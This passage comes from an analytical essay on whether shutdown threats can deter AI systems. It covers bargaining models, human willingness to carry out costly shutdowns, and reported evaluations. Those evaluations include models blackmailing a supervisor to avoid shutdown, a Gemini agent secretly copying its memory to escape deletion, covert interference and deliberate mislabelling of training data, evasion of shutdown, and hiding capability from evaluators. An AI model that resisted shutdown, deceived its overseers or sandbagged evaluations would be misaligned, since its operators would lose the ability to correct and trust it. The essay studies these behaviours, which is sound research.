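Another remedy Goldstein proposes is more trade between humans and AI, which *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops into a legal proposal. Their argument starts from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company gains by replacing an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the law would support it. An AI that understands this already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed, so a threat to shut it down for misbehaving gives it no further reason to behave.

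Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

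Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to resolve.

The obvious remedy, giving the AI a legal right not to be shut down, is fragile. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better, which might change the bottom left cell to 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI would then rather obey than fight. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, no transfer would work, because giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein also see no way for humans to promise credibly that they would keep honouring such a right as AI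 improved.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But humans and AI systems could make billions of small bargains, such as computing time in return for a cure for a cancer. Suppose this trade is worth 100 a year to each side and the AI has a yearly discount factor of 0.99. All future trade is then worth 10,000 to the AI, which makes peace worth 13,000, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trade is worth only 1,000, and the AI still prefers to attack. Patience therefore favours peace here, whereas in Saklakov's model it made seizing control attractive. Peace still requires each side to expect the other to hold back, since a side that expects an attack does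 better by fighting.

Letting AI systems own property would also make smaller punishments possible. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems without rights have nothing to lose, whereas an AI with property could face civil penalties, as a company does. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for operators who depend too heavily on an AI to shut it down. Fining an AI a month's computing time would not close any hospitals, so S is close to zero and the threat is easy to believe. On this account, rights are less a replacement for deterrence than a way to give operators threats they can carry out with little harm.

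Owning property could also make the AI more dangerous, for instance by letting it buy more computing power. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace outweigh this danger, but they limit their argument to moderately powerful systems. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

### How long humans have something to offer

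Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as AI approaches that point. Suppose an AI does not care about humans at all. In Mohseni's model, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI existed only if

AI's dependence on humans + cost humans can impose > share of resources humans need

The dependence is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The cost is the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. The last term is the share that would make humans as well off as they were before AI.

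Suppose humans need 30% of all resources. If the AI would lose half its output without them, and they could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 60% and a good deal is possible. Years later, the AI might lose only 15% without them. They might still be able to do the same amount of damage, but it would be only 2% of a much larger output. Their leverage would then be 17%, and the AI would prefer conflict to any deal that left them as well off as before.

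Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage will decline as AI improves. The assumption about the second kind fits an attack of fixed size, such as destroying one data centre. A switch that reached every copy of an AI would stop all its output, however much it had come to produce. For an AI that still runs entirely within its operators' reach, leverage shrinks mainly because using the switch would hurt the operators too much.

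The model captures part of that problem. In it, the more humans would lose if bargaining failed, the smaller the share they accept. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only what they would have if bargaining failed, or the minimum they needed to keep doing useful work for it, whichever was greater. If a shutdown would be ruinous, the AI could therefore drive a harder bargain with humans, leaving them worse off even if nobody ever threatened one.

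Humans who expect a more capable AI to leave them worse off might halt AI development, even when continuing could make both sides better off. Suppose humans and the AI now get 10 each. A more capable AI could produce 100 but would leave humans only 5, so humans halt development and keep their 10. A binding promise of 20 for humans would have given both sides more. Mohseni recommends making such commitments while humans can still halt the transition, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The promise would also need enforcement that still works if the AI becomes capable enough to find ways around it.

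A firm policy of halting highly capable AI has a further drawback, because it rewards systems that appear less capable. In Mohseni's model, a capable AI hides its ability if

cost of hiding < (1 − chance of detection) × value of continuing to run

If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch concealment 60% of the time, it will hide its ability whenever the loss from hiding is less than 4 on the same scale. The result assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such systems are not too common. An AI that shared human goals would also hide its ability if it valued continuing, so concealment would not be evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against making the decision to halt depend on capability alone. This is another reason to follow Schelling's advice to tie threats to overt acts, because an AI that expects a shutdown only for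 using a forbidden account has no need to do badly on a test.

Mohseni thinks the legal rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AI would keep the peace only while the AI gained more from trading with humans than from breaking the rules. If the AI no longer needed anything from people, the gains from trade would disappear. Mohseni therefore recommends, among other things, that humans keep the ability to threaten AI with penalties, since this would then be their only leverage.

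### AI that defers

Threats and trade both assume a conflict of aims, which some designs try to remove. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that aims only to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose an AI thinks a fuel contract has a 60% chance of earning its operators 10 and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Signing at once is worth 2 on average. If the AI waits for the operators to decide, and they always judge correctly, only a good contract goes ahead, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The AI leaves its off-switch alone without being threatened, because the operators' decision gives it information it needs.

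This works less well if the operators make mistakes. If they judge wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than signing at once. If they are wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 1. An AI that is 95% sure the contract is good will wait only if their error rate is below 5%. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. Random shutdowns, like lightning strikes, also give the AI no reason to keep the switch. Saklakov's model treats shutdown this way, as a fixed 1% risk.

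A ruinous shutdown cost also weakens the design. Suppose the only way to stop the contract is to turn off the whole system at a cost of 20. The operators will let a contract that costs them 10 go ahead, because stopping it would cost more. The AI then learns nothing from their silence about whether the contract is good, so waiting is worth no more than signing at once. If they could veto the contract on its own, waiting would again be worth 6. Operators therefore need cheap, narrow controls just as much for an AI built to defer as for one that responds to threats.

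Designers can't solve this just by making the AI very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the AI less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the AI can learn only from the person with the switch. An AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

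Experience may remove an AI's uncertainty about what people want. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an AI that learns people's preferences from their choices, such as between two risotto recipes, even when people cannot always tell similar options apart. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they find that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. After ten years of running hospitals, an AI might have little uncertainty left, and by then S might be very large.

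### AI that seeks its own shutdown

An AI built to want its own shutdown would not disable its off switch. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes putting such a system inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and a button outside it turns the AI off. Any ability that makes the AI dangerous should also let it reach the button. For example, visiting a particular website could open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained free access to the internet could shut itself down at once. An AI that cannot reach the button does useful work instead.

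The paper's informal proof that this would prevent dangerous AI depends on strong assumptions. Designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and those abilities have to develop gradually enough for a weaker system to reach the button first. That system must then press it immediately, and its makers must stop building stronger ones, though they might instead make the button harder to reach and keep building.

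Dependence creates a separate danger, because an AI might fail to reach the button for years, become essential to the country and then succeed. The country would then incur S even though the AI had broken no rule and no human had decided to turn it off. The proposed precaution is to use puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves.

In another version, the operators promise to shut the AI down once it has done its work. This promise has the same credibility problem as the threat, since operators who will not accept S to punish an AI for breaking the rules are unlikely to accept it to reward one for following them. An AI that predicts this has no reason to do the work. It could do better by causing enough trouble to make L larger than S, because the operators would then want to shut it down.

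### AI beyond the reach of threats

These approaches all assume that the AI is still within its makers' control or has something to gain from dealing with them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a November 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubts that threats could reach an uncontrolled AI, or that it would weigh them as a human adversary would. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

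The paper recommends three preparations instead. The first is careful monitoring, including studying rogue AI in realistic conditions on a machine with no network connection. The second is better secrecy, because developers currently train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. The third is to have dedicated teams and resources ready before an AI escapes.

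The paper's argument about reach is stronger than its argument about motives. An AI with copies on thousands of unknown machines would lose little if its operators shut down one data centre. But the paper gives little reason to think that such a system would be indifferent to every loss, and one that still needed scarce chips or electricity might respond to threats against its supply. The argument about reach applies only after an escape, so it does not count against threatening an AI that still runs in its operators' buildings. The advice about secrecy is relevant even before an escape, since an AI trained on public debates about the damage a shutdown would cause may have a good idea how reluctant people are to carry one out.

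### What has to work before threats can go

Operators can rely on a design that removes the need for threats only if the design succeeds. Suppose they are 90% sure that their AI defers to them. They probably do not need a threat, but they would want one if the AI turned out not to defer. Keeping the threat should do little to provoke the AI if they also reliably assure it that the threat applies only to misbehaviour. If they abandoned the threat because of an untested design and the design had failed, they would have no deterrent.

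Deals have a similar weakness, because they need credible promises from humans. Some of the devices that bind people to a threat could also bind them to a promise. A law could require owners to compensate any AI they retire early, using money already held in a trust. But a legislature can repeal the law, and a court would have to enforce it on behalf of an AI against its owner. An AI that can see its operators would be unwilling to carry out a ruinous shutdown can probably also see whether they would keep an old system running once a better one was available.

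Trading in small instalments reduces the trust a deal requires. If operators give an AI computing time at the end of each day in return for its work, neither side can lose more than a day's work or a day's computing time by being cheated. This protects ordinary trade, but it does not protect either side against a surprise attack, which has to succeed only once.

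## Would people carry out a costly shutdown?

If shutdown threats are empty, operators will back down whenever the shutdown cost, S, is larger than the avoidable loss, L. For doubtful threats to work, operators need to carry out a shutdown only some of the time, and one time in ten may be enough for an AI with a lot to lose. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to turn off an AI that a country depends on. The available evidence comes from smaller decisions, and it differs considerably depending on how much the people deciding stood to lose.

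### When the switch costs nothing

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes each with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions about pizza and pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared, and 13 of them left it on. Only 1 of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent left it on.

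Some of the 14 who left Nao on explained that it did not want to be off, or that they felt sorry for it. Others said that they had been free to choose, or were afraid of doing something wrong. Among those who switched it off, the plea raised the average hesitation from 4.7 to 10 seconds. The average was longest, at 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it pleaded. An AI that dispatches power is probably more like the businesslike robot than a chatty one, but each group had only about 20 people and their times varied widely.

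An earlier experiment had a different result. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, told people that switching off their robot would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot begged to stay on, but all 38 people in the analysis switched it off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and agreeable during an earlier game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The researchers warn that the groups were small (8 and 11 people in these two cases). Even with no refusals among 38 people, the true refusal rate could be as high as 8%.

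The most likely reason for the difference is that Bartneck's participants were instructed to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's were only given the option. Horstmann and colleagues mention two other experiments in which every participant obeyed an order to hurt a robot, in one case by smashing it with a hammer. An engineer ordered to disconnect an AI is therefore probably harder to dissuade than one who merely has permission. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react to a robot's shutdown, reports that people often hesitate either way. A half-minute delay would rarely matter, but an AI running hospitals could argue against its shutdown much more persuasively than Nao did.

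### Paying to punish

S and L were both close to zero in the robot experiments, but economists have studied punishments that cost the punisher money. In the ultimatum game, which Reed and DeScioli used in their study of angry faces, a responder who rejects the proposed split leaves both players with nothing. When strangers play once, a rejection prevents no later harm, so L is zero and S is the amount the responder turned down. Backward induction predicts that nobody will reject anything. In the many experiments since Werner Güth and colleagues introduced the game in 1982, people have rejected roughly half of offers below a fifth of the money.

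Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) found the same willingness in a public-goods game. They put 240 students into groups of four, and each student chose how much to pay into a fund that benefited the whole group. Each could then spend money to punish the others, who lost 3 for every 1 spent. The groups changed every round, so nobody could profit from improving another player's behaviour. Even so, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once in six rounds.

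People will therefore carry out a punishment that costs more than it saves them, at least when it costs a few dollars. Larger sums seem to change this. Lisa Cameron (1999) ran ultimatum games in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending, and found that responders were more willing to accept a given percentage when the stakes were higher. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) used stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, or about 1,600 hours' pay, in villages in north-east India. Their instructions encouraged low offers so that responders would have something to reject, but only 1 of 24 responders rejected an offer at the highest stakes.

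That is a rejection rate of about 4%, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as 21%. An AI that complies whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of shutdown could not safely cross the line based on this result.

Higher stakes do not always reduce punishment. Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser (2008) raised the stakes in a public-goods game in South Africa and found no significant change in punishment. The rules of the games may explain why this result differs from those in ultimatum games. In a public-goods game, people choose how much to spend on punishing, so they can keep the cost down. Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman (2006) found that they buy less punishment as its price rises. A responder in an ultimatum game can punish only by giving up the whole offer. Operators who can suspend a single credential can similarly limit their losses, while those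 with only a master switch face the responder's all-or-nothing choice.

Two further results suggest that governments would be less willing to punish than these individuals were. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) found that responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60–80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv (1998) found that groups of three accepted smaller offers than individuals did. A cabinet deciding on a national shutdown would be a group and would probably take longer than ten minutes, so any anger that made its threat believable may have faded by the time it decided.

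### Stopping agents and pausing projects

People do switch off misbehaving AI when little depends on it. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta was to make sure AI agents behave, shut down her own agent after it deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated instructions to stop. For her, S was losing an assistant and L was losing the rest of her inbox. Cases like this probably overstate how reliably people act, because someone who notices an agent misbehaving and lets it carry on is unlikely to end up in the news.

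AI companies have also accepted larger costs. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, and moved resources to safety work. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after the escape that its automatic shutdown failed to stop. That pause covered the training and evaluation of its newest models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company also said that it would not restart the training run in which the escape happened, and would instead begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

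For the model in that run, this was close to a permanent shutdown, and it followed directly from what the model had done. OpenAI lost the computing time it had spent and some of its lead over competitors. In the same week, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company had found the model more persistent at completing tasks and had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

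None of this took anything away from the public. 北京商报 reports that the September pause applied only to internal development, and that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running. When a company pauses development, its customers miss only an improvement they have never had, but when it withdraws a service, they lose something they have built their work around, and they know who took it away. These events therefore give an AI in training good reason to think that an escape would end its run, but they give an AI that runs payments much less evidence about whether people would shut it down.

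Anthropic's delay had an even smaller effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it would put off pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of building one) by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Other research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

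Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

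Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which limits what an AI could infer from it. A delay that comes regardless of an AI's conduct doesn't make misbehaving riskier than behaving, whereas OpenAI's pauses did. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That is a promise to act when L becomes enormous, and an AI could infer little from it about cases where S and L are close.

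### Withdrawing something people use

The closest thing to a test with a deployed AI came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had adapted their work to the old model, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify its products, so L was close to zero and the company lost little by giving way. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how OpenAI would treat a dangerous system, but it is better evidence about S. The replacement was already running and was better at most tasks, yet the withdrawal still caused so much distress that one of the world's largest AI companies reversed its decision. An estimate of S based on lost output would have left out nearly all of that distress.

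OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day, but with more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still have been several hundred thousand. They protested too, but OpenAI went ahead. Most people had moved to newer models by then, which lowered S without anyone having to become more resolute.

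A fallback also helped in an earlier case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The company had the previous version ready, so hardly anyone lost a service.

No AI company has yet withdrawn something on which lives depended, so evidence about larger shutdowns must come from other industries. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, American aviation officials ordered all of the roughly 4,500 civilian aircraft in the air to land. They had no plan for landing every aircraft and did not know how many more planes terrorists had hijacked. They accepted a very large S within minutes because L was visible on television and might have been growing.

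Japan's nuclear shutdown is a slower example. Reactors supplied almost 30% of the country's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Operators then stopped the remaining reactors one at a time for routine inspections, and local governments would not agree to restart them. The last one stopped in May 2012. The government feared power shortages that summer and had two reactors running again in July. Those stopped in 2013, and the country then went almost two years without nuclear power.

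This worked much like a permission that lapses, because each local government needed only to withhold its consent. Nobody had to order all the reactors off in one day, and it is hard to imagine a prime minister doing so. The shutdown may also have continued after S had overtaken L. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the resulting deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

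Both countries could manage without what they had turned off. Grounded passengers took trains or waited, and Japan burned more gas and oil. Neither case shows what people would do if they had no substitute.

### Officials and operators in a crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND in which 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, an attack through vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

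Players in all four exercises wanted to shut down the systems that might be infected. They also doubted that the United States could do this on a wide scale, and asked for ways to turn off only the riskiest systems. They expected the emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects but did not know how serious. So they were willing to act without knowing S, at least in a two-hour game where a shutdown had no real effects.

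Doubts about L made the players more aggressive. They said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour stronger preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In the ten-step example, by contrast, waiting for one more step always seemed prudent. The 26 deaths probably explain the difference. If an AI signs unauthorised contracts, its operators will have doubts but will not have seen a disaster, so they may well wait.

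The officials in these exercises could recommend a shutdown, but somebody else would usually have to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University describe six escalating responses, from monitoring an AI to cutting its electricity, and private companies control most of them. A developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons. A data centre operator may also be unwilling, and a court order could compel it only after some delay.

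Delay can remove the reason for a shutdown. Suppose an AI is doing 2 of damage a day and would continue for ten days, so L is 20 when its operators discover it. If S is 12, they should shut it down. But if a court takes five days to decide, L has fallen to 10 by the time the order arrives, and the shutdown would do more harm than it prevents. A company that wants to avoid a shutdown therefore has a good reason to appeal.

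The Brown paper gives the example of an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking and runs on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer of the underlying model controls neither the agent nor the computers it runs on. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could itself cause most of the failures on the ladder by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. A toy robot's plea kept 30% of people from pressing a button, so persuasion is a serious worry even before AI becomes very good at it.

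They think legal obstacles would matter less in an emergency that threatened civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard them. An AI that does moderate harm may therefore be safer from shutdown than one that does severe harm.

### The most extreme measures

If an AI had spread around the world, turning it off could require measures that would do far more damage than closing a few data centres. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three that the United States might attempt alone. He assesses only whether they would work, and leaves out efforts to deter or persuade the AI.

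The most destructive shutdown option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers inside, while the pulse could badly damage the power grid. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

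Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but industry, finance and public safety depend on it. One method is to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies of the records expired. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer also notes that none of the methods for shutting down the internet would remove an AI from machines it had already reached.

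The third option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. This would do the least collateral damage, but it is also the most speculative option, and people might lose control of these programs too.

These doubts about effectiveness weaken willingness as much as the costs do. If a measure has only a chance p of working, it is worth carrying out when

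p × L > S

With L at 1,000 and S at 300, people should act only if the chance of success is above 30%. The pulse could fail this test even if L were human extinction, because it might damage people's ability to fight back more than it damaged the AI. Vermeer says people would have to be sure the pulse would not do more harm than the AI. An AI able to make the same assessment would have reason to discount the threat, because people would be reluctant to carry it out and the AI might survive if they did.

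These figures are close to an upper limit on S because they apply to an AI that has already escaped. An AI that still runs in its operators' own buildings would cost much less to stop.

### What the polls measure

Public opinion appears to favour drastic action. In the September 2026 poll that Frazier cites, half of American adults said AI development should be paused. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced three bipartisan or Republican bills on controlling AI between late July and late September. One would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

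The poll asked about AI development, and a pause in development would let people keep every AI service they already use. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) found that people in experiments said they would pay about three times as much, on average, as they did pay when the money was real. A later review by James Murphy and colleagues (2005) put the typical ratio at only 1.35. Neither figure applies directly to shutdowns, but both suggest that support would shrink once respondents had to give something up.

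How strongly people feel also matters. Suppose 60% of voters mildly favour a shutdown and 10% would lose their jobs or medical care because of it. The 10% will call their representatives, just as GPT-4o's users complained to OpenAI, but most of the 60% will not.

Polls can still matter when officials expect voters to blame them for inaction. In Japan, public opposition to nuclear power kept reactors off because local politicians who faced those voters could block each restart. Support for a pause on AI would better predict a shutdown if someone accountable to the public had a similar veto.

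### How q changes with the cost

The evidence here bears on only one part of the response probability, q: the chance that operators act once they have noticed a violation.

When S is small, people who notice a violation usually seem to act on it, and a reasonable guess is that they do so 80–90% of the time. Detection then limits q more than willingness does. If operators notice half of all violations and act on 90% of those, q is 45%, and better monitoring could almost double it. Responses can also be slow. OpenAI's escaped model kept running for hours after a person had acknowledged the alert.

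When S is large, whether people carry out a shutdown depends heavily on whether L is visibly larger. American aviation officials thought L was larger, and at first many people in Japan did too. In Schelling's terms, such shutdowns carry out warnings, because the people responsible wanted to act anyway. An AI that visibly kills people should probably expect a better than even chance of being shut down, even at great cost.

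There is much less evidence about threats where S is larger than L. High-stakes ultimatum games suggest that the chance of people carrying out such a threat is between almost nothing and 20%. Responders in those games gave up their own money, while officials would mostly be spending other people's, and it is unclear whether that would make officials more or less likely to follow through. If operators also miss half of all violations, q is at most about 10%. That might deter an AI with decades of plans to protect, but not one with as much to gain as to lose. Requiring several bodies to agree before an AI can keep running could make shutdown considerably more likely, as it did for Japan's reactors.

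No one has yet had to decide whether to carry out a ruinous shutdown. The largest sum in the Indian experiment was less than a year's pay for one villager, and a shutdown that stopped a country's food, power and medicine would be a loss of a different kind. People appear less willing to punish at a loss as the loss grows, but there is no evidence on whether their willingness to carry out a ruinous shutdown would be 5%, one in a million or zero. With no record of such decisions, an AI would have to estimate it from smaller cases like these, from what people have written about the problem, and from whatever it knew about the particular people who controlled the switch.

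## Do AI systems predict human reluctance and respond to threats?

Operators' reluctance to shut down an AI matters only if the AI has something to lose, responds to the chance of a penalty, and can predict whether people will act. Researchers have tested AI models for each of these conditions, mostly in fictional workplace scenarios, but do not seem to have tested all three together.

### Is shutdown a loss to an AI?

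The best-known evidence comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. A model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

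Anthropic reduced misbehaviour mostly by teaching its models the reasons for good behaviour. When it trained a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though the dilemma in them was the user's and the AI only gave advice.

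A model trained this way may no longer mind being shut down, or it may mind as much as ever but consider blackmail wrong. A shutdown threat would be useless against the first kind of model but might still deter the second from other violations, and a blackmail test cannot distinguish them. The test may also exaggerate the improvement if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

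Lynch and colleagues placed 14 newer models in simulated jobs. In most of the failures they describe, the model was not trying to save itself. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it believed would stop another model from withdrawing consent. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs but nearly always told the team.

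One of the additional cases concerns the model's own shutdown. A Gemini agent had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, the agent wrote "I can't risk being deleted" and copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove the copy, it made a secret one. This is a single simulated transcript from a search designed to find failures, so it shows that a 2026 model can treat deletion as a loss, but not how often this happens.

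Some models may care more about what happens to their values than about staying on. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled this way to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said the opposite label would have that effect, the model was wrong only 3% of the time. Models from other companies changed their answers much less, but the transcripts all involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

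For an AI like this, the loss from a shutdown (k) would be small if a successor had the same values. But if its operators use its misconduct to train those values out of later models, it may lose a great deal, which would give it more reason both to obey and to hide what it does.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied the trade-off more systematically in one small open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, which gave 252 dilemmas. In each, the model could do the harm to protect the goal or refuse and lose the goal. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards harm, on a log-odds scale, and found that it roughly followed

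lean towards harm = a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

where a, b and c are constants. The model had rated importance and severity in separate comparisons that never paired a goal with a harm. Even so, the formula explained 56% of the variation in dilemmas that Jaipersaud and Creager had held back, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone.

This resembles the weighing of gains and losses that deterrence needs, although the harms fell on other people rather than on the model. The model was also more likely to choose harm when its goal was more important. The goals in the earlier blackmail and training experiments ranked near the middle of the importance scale, and keeping a country's hospitals running would presumably rank higher. As people depend on AI for more important work, S rises, and the AI may also become more willing to do harm to protect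 that work.

In a simulated mailbox, the model took the harmful action less often when the prompt told it less. The rate was 45% when the prompt stated the dilemma outright, 25% when the model had to infer which action would protect its goal, and 2.8% when it also had to search for the facts. But only 16% of the runs in that last condition reached a decision, and the model took the harmful action in more than one in six of those. A more capable model would probably reach a decision more often, so the 2.8% is poor evidence of restraint.

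*Revisiting the shutdown problem* casts doubt on whether experiments have shown much resistance to shutdown. It examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who set 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else.

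Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. They got the same result by explaining that they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder when told this. More likely, the models were trying to finish the maths problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle, in which case k is only the value of the unfinished work.

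### Does the chance of a sanction change what models do?

The most direct test is *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. It reused the blackmail scenario with Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1, all from 2025. The system prompt gave the probability of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, as the stated probability rose. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning.

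It is unclear what the audits threatened. The model in this scenario already expects to be shut down, so r, its chance of being shut down even if it behaves, is close to 100%. Threatening to shut it down for blackmail would add almost nothing, yet the audits still reduced blackmail. They may have worked by denial, since blackmail is less likely to succeed if an auditor will read the emails. Mentioning an audit may also have reminded the model that blackmail was against the rules. A reminder should work about as well when the chance of an audit is 5% as when it is 95%, so the fall in blackmail as that chance rose slightly favours denial, though a higher figure could also be a stronger reminder.

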